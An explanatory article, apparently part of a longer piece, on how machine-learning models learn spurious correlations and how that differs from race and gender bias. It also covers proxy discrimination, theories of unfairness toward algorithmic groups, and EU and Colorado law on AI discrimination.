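Bayat and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data, which they explain as if it were pictures of cows and camels. In training, 90% of the animals appear on their usual background, cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal always determines the label, but the background is easier to learn. When the pictures had no individual details, the model learned the background first, then learned to use the animal to classify the exceptions, and eventually classified new exceptions correctly too. When each picture had its own random details, the model used them to memorise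 the exceptions and never learned to use the animal.

They also proved a version of this result for linear models, which add up weighted features. If there are enough individual details and the model learns the background fast enough, it gets every training case right, but its predictions for new cases follow the background. In the X-ray example, such a model would diagnose all 1,000 training patients correctly, so its training score would not reveal that it misdiagnoses every new patient who breaks the pattern.

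There is some evidence for the same process in real networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes the memorisation of minority examples to a small portion of a network's neurons. Accuracy on minority examples was high in training but low in testing.

Bigger models are not always worse. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, showed that in one mathematical model, adding parameters has the same effect as changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. They also proved that the penalty strength that minimises error on data like the training data does not minimise reliance on the shortcut. Weakening the penalty slightly from that setting would reduce the reliance but make the model less accurate on such data. A developer who tunes a model only for accuracy on familiar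 data may therefore have to accept some shortcut learning.

### Optimisers and learning rates

The effect of model size also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the weights at each step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network at different rates. Higher rates consistently reduced reliance on shortcuts, up to the point where training broke down.

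In one test, colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images but did not predict the digit in the test images. The gap in test accuracy between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 percentage points for a small network, 23 for the larger ResNet18 and 31 for the still larger ResNet50. The larger networks were much more sensitive to the learning rate, a setting that developers often choose for other reasons, such as speed.

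Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to mistakes the network makes with high confidence. Large steps quickly make a network very confident, so the few exceptions dominate the loss, as they did in the X-ray example at 99% confidence. The resulting large corrections disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the shortcut. Small steps disrupt those parts less, so the network can keep the shortcut while it memorises the exceptions. The explanation fits their measurements, but they describe it as far from complete. It is also in tension with earlier work, cited by Ye and colleagues, that associates large learning rates with simple patterns and small ones with complex patterns and memorisation.

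The optimiser, the procedure that uses the loss to adjust the weights, also affects how quickly each feature grows. SGD changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss, so the strongest feature tends to grow first. Adam, another widely used optimiser, rescales the step for each weight, which helps weaker features grow alongside the strongest one.

Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in the corner. Zeros had a red patch, while ones and twos had a green patch. When the researchers swapped the colours in the test images, networks trained with SGD were 66.6% accurate and networks trained with Adam were 86% accurate. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and several other standard tests. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, however, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 0.81%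 to 14.17%.

A newer optimiser called Muon learns strong and weak features at the same rate. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that Muon does not always do better than SGD, so simplicity bias is not the whole problem. The networks were trained on images of digits, each with an extra pixel in a position that gave away the answer, then tested on images without it. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

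They also found that SGD could outperform Adam in this setting, which limits how far the results of Vasudeva and colleagues generalise. An optimiser that learns the strongest feature first helps if that feature is genuine but does harm if it is a shortcut, and the developer often does not know which it is. Two teams could therefore train the same network on the same records and get models that misjudge different numbers of people because they used different settings.

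### Biased decisions can shape later training data

A deployed model's predictions can affect the data that developers use to train the next one. Suppose the two hospitals record the X-ray model's output as the diagnosis for their next 1,000 patients, and nobody corrects the mistakes. The marker then matches the recorded diagnosis in all 1,000 cases, because the model based its predictions on the marker. If the new patients are like the old ones, the shadow matches the recorded diagnosis in only 770 cases, those where the shadow and the marker agree.

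A developer then trains a new model on all 2,000 records. The marker's apparent accuracy has risen from 95% to 97.5%, while the shadow's has fallen from 80% to 78.5%. The marker's pattern still fails for 5% of patients, but half of them have a wrong diagnosis on file that makes them appear to fit it, so exceptions make up only 2.5% of the records.

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it approves. It can discover that its model wrongly approved someone when the borrower defaults, but if the model wrongly refuses Jamila, she never gets the chance to repay, so the records never show the mistake. The lender could collect data for years without learning that her name doesn't predict whether she will repay. With crime data, the model's predictions can even help produce the labels. If police send more patrols to a neighbourhood because the model predicts more crime there from past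 arrests, the extra patrols will probably make more arrests, whether or not there is more crime.

The strength of such loops depends on how often someone checks predictions against an independent source, such as a laboratory test for pneumonia, and on whether models reproduce the patterns in their data or exaggerate them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research on classifiers which found that exaggeration happens mainly when a case's group is easier to recognise than its correct label. The question is more open for language models, because developers increasingly train them on text that other models wrote. Biderman and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether this makes bias harder to detect or compounds it through feedback.

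## How does this differ from race and gender bias?

An incorrect correlation causes errors, whereas race and gender bias concerns who suffers from them. A model can have either problem or both. In the X-ray example, the misdiagnosed patients were 25 men and 25 women. If all 50 had been women, the same metal marker would have produced gender bias.

*A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 415 papers and found persistent confusion between two problems, that a model performs worse for some groups and that its predictions depend on an attribute. Several papers cited one problem as their motivation and then tackled the other. Dependence on an attribute is a broad category that includes both relying on sex in credit decisions and relying on texture to recognise objects.

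Mehta measures both kinds of dependence with one formula:

I(Ŷ; A | Y)

Conditional mutual information measures how much information the prediction Ŷ gives about an attribute A when the true label Y is already known. It is zero if Ŷ and A are unrelated among examples with the same label. The calculation is the same whether A is a person's sex or the background of a photograph. A high value therefore shows that predictions are related to the attribute, but not why or whether the law protects that attribute.

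### Four combinations of cause and victim

The table separates the cause of an error from the people it harms.

| | Harms people who share a protected attribute | Harms people who do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Caused by an incorrect correlation** | Women whom a program misclassifies because it treats make-up as a sign of female sex | Melanoma patients whom a model passes as healthy because of a plaster |
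| **Caused by something else** | Dark-skinned women, if the training data contain too few of them; applicants whom a program rejects because past selectors did | Reliable customers who pay a high deposit because 5% of similar customers leave debts |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some face recognition programs that learned from photographs of celebrities. Female celebrities tend to wear more make-up than other women, so the programs learned to treat make-up as a sign of female sex. That sign is less reliable for ordinary women, so the programs worked less well for women than for men. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of medical need belongs in the same category, because low spending was a misleading sign of low need among Black patients.

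*Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, on images in which plasters appeared mostly next to harmless lesions. The models came to associate plasters with harmlessness, so they could miss a melanoma that had a plaster beside it. The patients at risk need not share a sex or an ethnicity.

A protected group can also suffer without any incorrect correlation. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that face recognition worked especially badly for dark-skinned women, and traced this to training data with too few women and too few dark-skinned people. The gap between women and men might instead come from programs relying on make-up. Adding more photographs of female celebrities might fix the shortage of examples, but it would not stop a program from relying on make-up.

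A model can also learn past discrimination accurately. In the 1980s, an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to imitate the staff who selected students. To match their past decisions, he gave applicants negative weights for being female and for being non-Caucasian. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) reports that the Commission for Racial Equality found the school had discriminated illegally. The correlations the program used were correct if its task was to reproduce the selectors' choices, but incorrect if its task was to find good future doctors, in which case the example belongs one row higher in the table.

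A clearer example is a bank that relies on income to score loan applicants. The correlation is correct, since income does help predict repayment, but Black Americans have lower incomes on average, partly because of past injustice. A model with accurate data and no information about race will still give Black applicants lower scores on average. Deborah Hellman argues that acting on such a score compounds the earlier injustice, which gives the bank a moral reason not to do so, although other reasons can outweigh it.

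The last cell contains errors that don't come from a statistical mistake. If 5% of customers like Alice leave debts, a company that treats them all as risky will be wrong about the other 95%.

### Three relations between a shortcut and a protected attribute

Sometimes the shortcut is the protected attribute. In the celebrity photographs in which 95% of the blond people are women, models use gender to predict hair colour, so shortcut learning and gender bias are the same thing here. Mehta reports that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 95.6%, but only 47.2% for the combination of hair colour and gender with the lowest accuracy. Blond men are most at risk of error because they break the pattern, so a gender shortcut can harm members of the sex that doesn't usually face discrimination.

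In other cases the shortcut is a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute because the two go together. Relying on one can produce proxy discrimination, as it did at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used an algorithm to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived near their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but students with a migration background usually live closer to their parents, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024).

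The algorithm scored more than 350,000 students, and the government later apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that the algorithm's risk factors rested on "experience and common sense", without objective justification. The algorithm was not trained on past cases. It is therefore clearer that a protected group was harmed than whether the correlations were correct. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students of non-European descent received more visits even when their risk scores were low, so the algorithm was not the only cause of the harm.

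Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what makes a feature a proxy. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) compares several accounts using two examples. In one, a life insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the other, a bank uses postcodes, which are correlated with race.

On one account, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the protected attribute. This covers the Facebook group but not the postcode, which also predicts repayment because it reflects wealth. On another account, past injustice must explain the correlation. That covers the postcode, because of housing segregation, but probably not the Facebook group, since people with a disease would seek each other out even in a just society. In constitutional cases, American courts have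 sometimes looked at intentions instead. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that a hiring preference for veterans was not sex discrimination, although nearly 98% of veterans were men, because it found no intention to exclude women.

Hellman concludes that the right account depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes. The statistical sense of "proxy" used here is enough to determine who bears the burden of a decision, but not whether anyone has acted wrongly.

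Finally, a shortcut may have no connection to any protected attribute. Pahde and colleagues give the examples of rulers in skin images, watermarks from scanners and signs of which hospital took an X-ray. Whether a shortcut is a proxy depends on the population as well as the feature. A hospital's marker is unconnected to ethnicity if every hospital draws its patients from the same mix of people, but it becomes a proxy if one hospital serves a mainly immigrant district.

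### The electricity deposit

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use a hypothetical electricity company to distinguish the last two relations. The company's records show that among customers who drive a particular model of car, live in a particular postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987, 5% disappear owing an average of €1,000 each. The company therefore demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone who fits this description. Their neighbours, who have left no such debts, pay a deposit of €100.

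In one version of the example, 90% of the people in the high-deposit group have dark skin and 95% of their neighbours are white, though the company does not know this. In the other version, the group has the same mix of ethnicities, ages and sexes as the whole country.

The table shows who pays, assuming 1,000 customers in the high-deposit group, 1,000 neighbours, and only two skin colours. The version that matches the country's population also assumes that 10% of the people in each set have dark skin.

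| | Group is mostly dark-skinned | Group mirrors the country |
|---|---|---|
| Members who leave debts | 50 | 50 |
| Reliable members who pay €1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Dark-skinned customers who pay €1,000 | 900 of 950 (95%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White customers who pay €1,000 | 100 of 1,050 (10%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) |

In both versions, the company holds €1 million in deposits against expected losses of €50,000, and 19 in 20 people who pay the high deposit would have cost it nothing. But the burden depends on skin colour only when the group is mostly dark-skinned.

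The percentages can also be used to measure how strong a proxy the group is. Dark-skinned customers are about ten times as likely as white customers to be in the mostly dark-skinned group, and equally likely to be in the group that mirrors the country. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that lenders use this ratio, known as a Bayes factor, to identify proxies. A fixed percentage cutoff would be unfair to small minorities. For example, flagging a feature value only when at least 95% of the people who share it are from one group would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

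Sharma's test examines one feature at a time. The car, the postcode and the birth years might each reveal little about skin colour but reveal a lot together, so the company would have to test the combination as a single feature. Stricter definitions exclude this case. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025), for example, counts a reason for a decision as a factor of proxy discrimination only if everyone it applies to shares the same protected attribute, as in its example of a credit decision whose stated reasons never mention gender but apply only to men. A group that is 90% dark-skinned does not meet that condition.

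Neither version necessarily involves an incorrect correlation. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius assume that the 5% figure correctly predicts future debts, so the pattern is incorrect only if a person's car and birth year should have no bearing on the deposit. Suppose instead that the 5% was a coincidence and that future members leave no debts. The correlation would be incorrect, and all 1,000 members would pay the higher deposit needlessly. The last two rows of the table would still be the same, because the cause of the error does not determine which people it affects.

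### Why deleting race or gender does not remove proxy discrimination

The electricity company's records never included skin colour, so deleting it cannot solve the problem. Other features in the records already contain that information, a situation researchers call redundant encoding. If the company stops using postcodes, a learning algorithm can use another feature that is correlated with skin colour, perhaps a little less strongly. Hellman points out that this requires no bad motive, since the algorithm only uses whatever predicts the outcome.

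*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* demonstrates the effect experimentally. The researchers changed some or all of a disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, trained models without the protected attribute, and tested them on unaltered records. In an income dataset, changing the labels of 20% of the high-earning women widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 8 to 21 percentage points. Changing all of them widened it to 55 points.

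The models could single out women only because other features revealed who was a woman. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, a separate model using the same features could identify the woman about 93% of the time. In a dataset about employment, the equivalent figure for ethnicity was only 68%, and changing every favourable label in the disadvantaged group widened the gap only from 5 to 9 points. Removing the features most closely tied to the protected attribute reduced the damage from false labels.

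However, removing proxies can also remove useful information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who observe that the same features are often relevant to the decision. A postcode may reveal ethnicity and also help to predict repayment. Sharma suggests altering such a feature instead of deleting it. For example, a lender could cap the recorded length of a credit history, so that a very long one no longer identifies an older applicant but a short one still indicates inexperience with credit.

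### Why equalising outcomes does not help the group that mirrors the country

Another common remedy is to equalize outcomes across protected groups. This would help in the mostly dark-skinned version, where 95% of dark-skinned customers and 10% of white customers pay the high deposit. In the version that mirrors the country, half of each group pays it. If people of each skin colour are equally likely to leave debts, the error rates are equal too, so the company already satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

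*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) shows that, across many bias mitigation methods and prediction tasks, larger gains in measured fairness came with larger decreases in the privileged group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, and larger increases in the same rates for the unprivileged group. When there is no gap between the groups, these methods have nothing to shift, so Alice and the other 949 reliable customers would go on paying.

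### How far the two kinds overlap

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius separate the two kinds of harm for analysis, but say that they overlap in practice. They also admit that the group that mirrors the country's population is far-fetched. Taken literally, it is impossible, because people born between 1981 and 1987 cannot have the same mix of ages as the whole population. Using choice of web browser instead of birth year would remove the contradiction, but the example shows how hard it is to describe a group of real people without bringing in a protected attribute.

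Poverty is the most important link between the two kinds of unfairness. Features such as cars, postcodes and phones often reflect how much money people have, and in many countries wealth is correlated with skin colour. A pattern that burdens poor people will therefore often burden ethnic minorities more than others. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an exception, an American online shop that charged more in rural areas, where customers had few other shops to go to. Rural Americans are poorer on average than people in large cities, but they are also more likely to be white.

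Jamila's low score may be a coincidence, but such coincidences are more likely to affect people with uncommon names. Suppose that 9,000 of a lender's 10,000 past borrowers belong to a majority whose first names are each shared by 30 borrowers, while the other 1,000 belong to a minority whose names are each shared by three. In both groups, 10% default. The chance that all three borrowers with a given minority name defaulted is one in 1,000. There are about 333 such names, so there is a 28% chance that at least one of them appears to predict default perfectly. For the majority's names, the chance is practically zero.

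The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, quoted by Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, argues more generally that models tend to be worse at judging minorities because there is always less data about them, and that patterns that hold for the majority may fail within a minority. The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* suggest that this effect is often small. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely widened the gap in true positive rates significantly in only two of eight comparisons. For instance, a model for skin conditions had a gap of 11 points instead of 9 when it was trained only on light-skinned patients.

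A shortage of data probably matters most when the groups follow different patterns. If the same features predict the outcome in both groups, a model can learn about one from the other. The experiments removed people but never added any, so they cannot rule out that the gaps in the original data came partly from small group sizes.

A model can also fail to separate a shortcut from a protected attribute. Pahde and colleagues note that a melanoma model may not cleanly distinguish colour patterns in a lesion from natural differences in skin tone. Some philosophers question whether an attribute and its proxies are distinct at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that if society steers men towards mathematics, then having a mathematics degree is part of what it is, socially, to be a man. On this view, a hiring model that favours mathematics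 graduates would be using sex even if it had no record of anyone's sex.

The overlap has a practical benefit. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained models of faces using attributes such as nose size to counteract bias. This reduced the gaps between genders and between age groups without using gender or age in training. The method depends on the chosen attributes being correlated with the protected ones, so it offers little protection to people about whom a model makes errors for reasons unrelated to either.

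These objections make the line between protected and unprotected victims a matter of degree, but the two complaints remain distinct. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 people in the high-deposit group have dark skin, compared with 50 of their 1,000 neighbours. Then 75% of dark-skinned customers and 47% of white customers pay the high deposit, which is a serious racial disparity. The company could remove it by exempting 50 dark-skinned members of the group and charging 50 white neighbours instead. Half of each racial group would then pay, but about 950 of the 1,000 people paying would still be reliable customers.

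## Is it unfair to misjudge people on grounds that no law protects?

A customer who always pays her bills has an obvious grievance if an electricity company charges her a high deposit because of her car, postcode and birth year. But discrimination law will rarely help her if the people charged high deposits have the same ethnic mix as the country. That is a gap in the law if the company has wronged her, but not if she has merely been unlucky.

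Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that such treatment can be unfair, depending on the circumstances, because it may deepen inequality, rest on seemingly irrelevant criteria or be wrong about the individual.

### Inequality, irrelevance and individual error

The argument from inequality is that poor people often pay more. If the people who pay the high electricity deposit are mostly poor, a bank may use the same pattern to charge them higher interest, so a single correlation costs them money twice. This complaint is serious, but it is mainly about burdening the poor. It applies just as much when the prediction is correct, and it doesn't cover a well-off applicant whom a model rejects because of a coincidence.

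The argument from irrelevance applies to some Dutch car insurers, which charged customers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who cite a 2017 article by the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond, presume that the insurers had found more accidents among people at such addresses. An insurer does not need to know why, as long as the letter predicts accidents reliably enough. But a careful driver in flat 4A may well object that the letter has nothing to do with how she drives.

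Perhaps apartment numbers with letters are more common in old buildings that landlords have divided up, on crowded streets where parked cars get scraped. If so, the surcharge would seem less strange, although a customer with a garage could still object. But if the link was a coincidence in the insurers' records, they were charging people in 4A more than people in 4 for the same risk. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not establish which it was, so the case is evidence that insurers use odd criteria, but not that this correlation was incorrect. It also shows that whether a criterion seems irrelevant is a weak test of unfairness, because that depends on what the customer knows.

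The third argument is that a prediction can be right about a group and wrong about a reliable customer like Alice. This is true of every prediction short of certainty, so on its own the argument would make all of them unfair. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, cites a narrower version from the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, who argues that a company that relies too heavily on statistics can fail to treat someone as an individual if better evidence about her is reasonably available. On this view, a customer with ten years of paid bills has a stronger complaint than a new customer the company knows nothing about. Eidelson accepts that the duty to look for such evidence has limits, but he doesn't settle what they are.

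### Artificial immutability

Wachter's theory is about algorithmic groups, her term for people whom a model treats alike because they share traits in the data, whether or not they see themselves as a group. Her examples include dog owners, video gamers and people who move a computer mouse in a certain way. She concedes that these groups do not fit the usual reasons for legal protection. Their members typically have no history of oppression and no shared social identity. Nor does a program look down on them the way a racist employer looks down on Black applicants.

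She bases her argument instead on the harm they suffer. In Wachter's view, discrimination law exists to protect people's access to things like jobs, loans, education and health care, so that they can plan their lives. They can only plan if the criteria for access are stable, transparent, sensibly connected to the decision and ethically acceptable. A student who knows that universities look at grades can study harder. If a model judges her by criteria she can't act on, she has no more control over the result than over her age. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and identifies five sources of it.

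| Source | Why the person has no control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | She doesn't know which group she is in or how it affects the decision | A lender keeps its data and criteria secret |
| Vagueness | She knows the criterion, but not what counts as a good result or how much it matters | A bank discloses that Facebook friends affect loan decisions, but not which friends help |
| Instability | The criteria change before she can act on them | A model keeps learning from new data |
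| Involuntariness and invisibility | The data come from behaviour that she can't control or doesn't know anyone is recording | Software tracks eye movements in a job interview |
| Lack of social concept | No human idea corresponds to the group | A model groups people by patterns of clicks |

Wachter gives several examples of companies using such criteria, including lenders that consider how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters in forms. Her sources for these are mostly press reports from 2012 and 2013, so they are better evidence that companies have tried such criteria than that the practice is common.

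The theory describes some incorrect correlations well. A first name that predicts default by coincidence may stop mattering when the lender retrains its model, and another name may take its place. *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022), an interview about the paper, discusses a similar case, in which an applicant loses a job one day because of her web browser and the next because of her shopping habits.

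But lack of control can't be the whole problem, because a patient has no control over the shadow on her lung either, and nobody thinks it unfair to diagnose pneumonia from it. Relying on the hospital's metal marker is objectionable because the marker has nothing to do with her lungs. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius raise a similar doubt about immutability. Music schools select for talent, though nobody chooses it, and the law protects religion, though people can in theory change it.

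Wachter allows for this by accepting criteria outside a person's control if they have a proven or intuitive link to the decision, such as height in basketball or eyesight for pilots. With this exception, the theory depends at least as much on whether the link is sound as on whether the person controls the criterion. The exception may be too broad, because a link can be intuitive and still be wrong. The Dutch student grants agency, for example, defended its risk factors as common sense.

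The apartment letter fits the theory less well than scrolling speed does. The letter is stable and easy to understand, and a customer could in principle move once the insurer discloses it. The remaining complaint is that a letter has no proper connection with driving.

Wachter proposes that decision-makers should have to justify using a group if people can't control whether they belong to it and the decision could damage their chances in life. She says in the interview that it would be "mad" to ban the use of groups. Her rule would be useful for incorrect correlations, because a lender that had to justify relying on first names would have to check whether they predict anything.

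### When many decision-makers use the same rule

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone by itself. An employer who rejects applicants because she dislikes the font on their CVs is being foolish, but the applicants can apply elsewhere. The moral problem arises when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, because a person can then lose many opportunities for no good reason.

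Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to ten lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. That makes 1,000 wrongful refusals. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, about 65% of the applicants get at least one refusal, but the chance that all ten lenders refuse a particular applicant is one in ten billion. If the lenders all use the same model, the 1,000 refusals fall on the same 100 people, who cannot borrow from any of the ten.

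On this account, the source of an incorrect correlation matters. If the three borrowers named Jamila who defaulted are all in one lender's records, other lenders will probably not make the same mistake. If the coincidence is in a national credit database, the lenders that use it could all misjudge the next Jamila. One remedy is to add some randomness to the decisions, so that different firms misjudge different people.

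The argument is weaker when a single decision can do serious harm. If a model classifies a melanoma as harmless, the patient may not get a second opinion in time. Someone who applies for state benefits has only one agency to apply to. These people have a complaint even if no other organisation uses the same model.

### The case against

Lenders, insurers and doctors have to judge people partly by what happened to similar people. A lender that refused to generalise would have to charge everyone the same interest, so reliable borrowers would pay for unreliable ones. This is a good defence of accurate generalisations, including some that are hard on individuals. It does not justify relying on an incorrect correlation, because rejecting a reliable borrower on that basis loses the lender a good customer without protecting it from a default.

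The lender might still be blameless. A careful doctor can misdiagnose a patient without wronging them, and a lender that tested its model properly may have missed something. How much testing it owes applicants is debatable, but it presumably owes them more for a mortgage than for a discount voucher.

Another objection is that error is not discrimination. Many theorists think discrimination law exists to help groups with a history of subordination. Wachter cites Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that equality aims to end oppression and domination, and Sophia Moreau, who emphasises the subordination and stigmatisation of protected groups. People in flats with letters have no such history. Discrimination claims also usually need a comparator, a similar person or group that was treated better, and an algorithm's groups may change too quickly to provide one. Some scholars regard random private decisions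 as fairer than the alternatives because they don't take race or sex into account.

These are good reasons to distinguish Jamila's case from racial discrimination, but they do not make her treatment fair. On non-comparative accounts of fairness, a decision can wrong someone without being discriminatory. According to Wachter, Moreau bases discrimination law on freedoms that each person is owed regardless of what others have, so a claimant would not need to show that someone else was treated better.

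Discrimination law might also become weaker in practice if it covered everyone. When legislators name a ground such as sexual orientation, they publicly reject treating people worse because of it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius value this symbolism. They also warn that a law against all unjustified differences in treatment would bring courts trivial cases, such as disputes over slightly different taxes on different cars, and would leave companies unsure which criteria they could use.

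The European Court of Human Rights has a partial solution. It requires very weighty reasons for treating people differently because of their ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation, but accepts weaker reasons for differences based on more neutral grounds. A court could therefore hear a complaint about apartment numbers without equating it with racism, though it would still have to spend time on the case.

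### Open, closed and hybrid lists

Whether such a complaint can reach a court depends largely on how the law lists its protected grounds. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguish open, closed and hybrid systems. The table applies their distinction to the Dutch surcharge and leaves out other limits on each law.

| List of grounds | European example | Can a customer challenge the apartment letter itself? |
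|---|---|---|
| Open: names no grounds | Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which everyone is equal before the law | Yes, in theory |
| Closed: names every ground it covers | The EU's non-discrimination directives | No, unless she can connect it to a listed ground |
| Hybrid: gives examples and leaves room for others | Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights | Perhaps, if the court accepts it as a similar ground |

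The EU directives each cover only particular grounds, and some cover only particular areas of life. The Employment Equality Directive, for example, lists religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but applies only to work. The Racial Equality Directive covers racial or ethnic origin in many more settings.

The directives also prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A customer could rely on this prohibition if people of her ethnic origin were more likely to live in flats with letters. She would need evidence of that, which can be hard to get, and the insurer could still defend the surcharge by giving an objective justification. She would have no claim if the residents of such flats were ethnically typical of the country.

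Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race, religion and several others, and the list ends with "other status". The court uses the named grounds as a guide to what else counts as "other status", and has not read the phrase as covering every difference.

Even if an apartment number did count, Article 14 applies only in connection with another Convention right, and people can bring cases only against states. A customer would therefore have to argue that her government had failed to protect her from the insurer.

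Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend that countries adopt a general hybrid provision that people can use directly against companies as well as public bodies. The existing closed laws would remain, and the provision would cover cases they miss. An organisation would have to show that its distinction served a legitimate aim, was necessary and did not impose a disproportionate burden. Courts could also come to treat poverty as a suspect ground. They admit that this system would give companies less certainty than a closed list.

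Their proposal would help with incorrect correlations mainly because it requires a justification. An insurer could not show that a surcharge was necessary if the letter did not predict accidents. But Wachter points out that discrimination law can help only people who know that someone has wronged them.

Data protection law applies regardless of the grounds for a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed in 2022 that the rules on automated decisions had hardly ever been applied. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice broadened Article 22's reach by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

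### How AI laws define the wrong

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the first comprehensive AI law passed by a US state, defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of characteristics such as age, race, sex, disability or limited proficiency in English. The list ended with any "other classification protected" under state or federal law. That phrase resembles "other status" in Article 14, but it added only grounds that another law already protected, so the list was effectively closed.

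The act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A lender would have had to consider whether its model disadvantaged women, but not whether it disadvantaged people named Jamila, unless the name was a proxy for a protected trait such as ethnicity.

The duty never took effect. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the act, mainly on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The governor signed a replacement on May 14. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the concept altogether. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again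 Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators had removed important safety and testing requirements.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives people procedural rights instead. If an automated system materially influences a decision to refuse someone a job, a loan or insurance, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

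None of these rights depends on a protected ground, so the new law offers Jamila something the old one did not. Correcting her data would not help, since the lender has her name right and the law does not require anyone to correct a prediction or score. Human review might help, because the reviewer has to consider relevant primary evidence, which should include her finances, and must not simply default to the model's output. But even if the reviewer approves her loan, the law does not require the lender to look for other applicants with the same problem.

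*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed in late November that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions. Colorado's rules for implementing it were still in draft in October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published. Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" gave businesses nothing concrete to plan around. As of early December 2026, neither version of Colorado's law is in effect.

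Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must also take appropriate measures against the biases they find. These rules were originally due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

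The act does not define bias, and only its reference to prohibited discrimination depends directly on protected grounds. If plasters in the training images make a model miss melanomas, that bias threatens patients' health whoever they are. Article 10 also requires data to reflect the geographical and practical setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A provider that applied this carefully would have to check whether a pattern from two hospitals holds at a third. But Article 10 covers only high-risk uses, which include pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance, so it would not require a car insurer to check whether apartment letters predict accidents.

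## Where has this been found in real systems?

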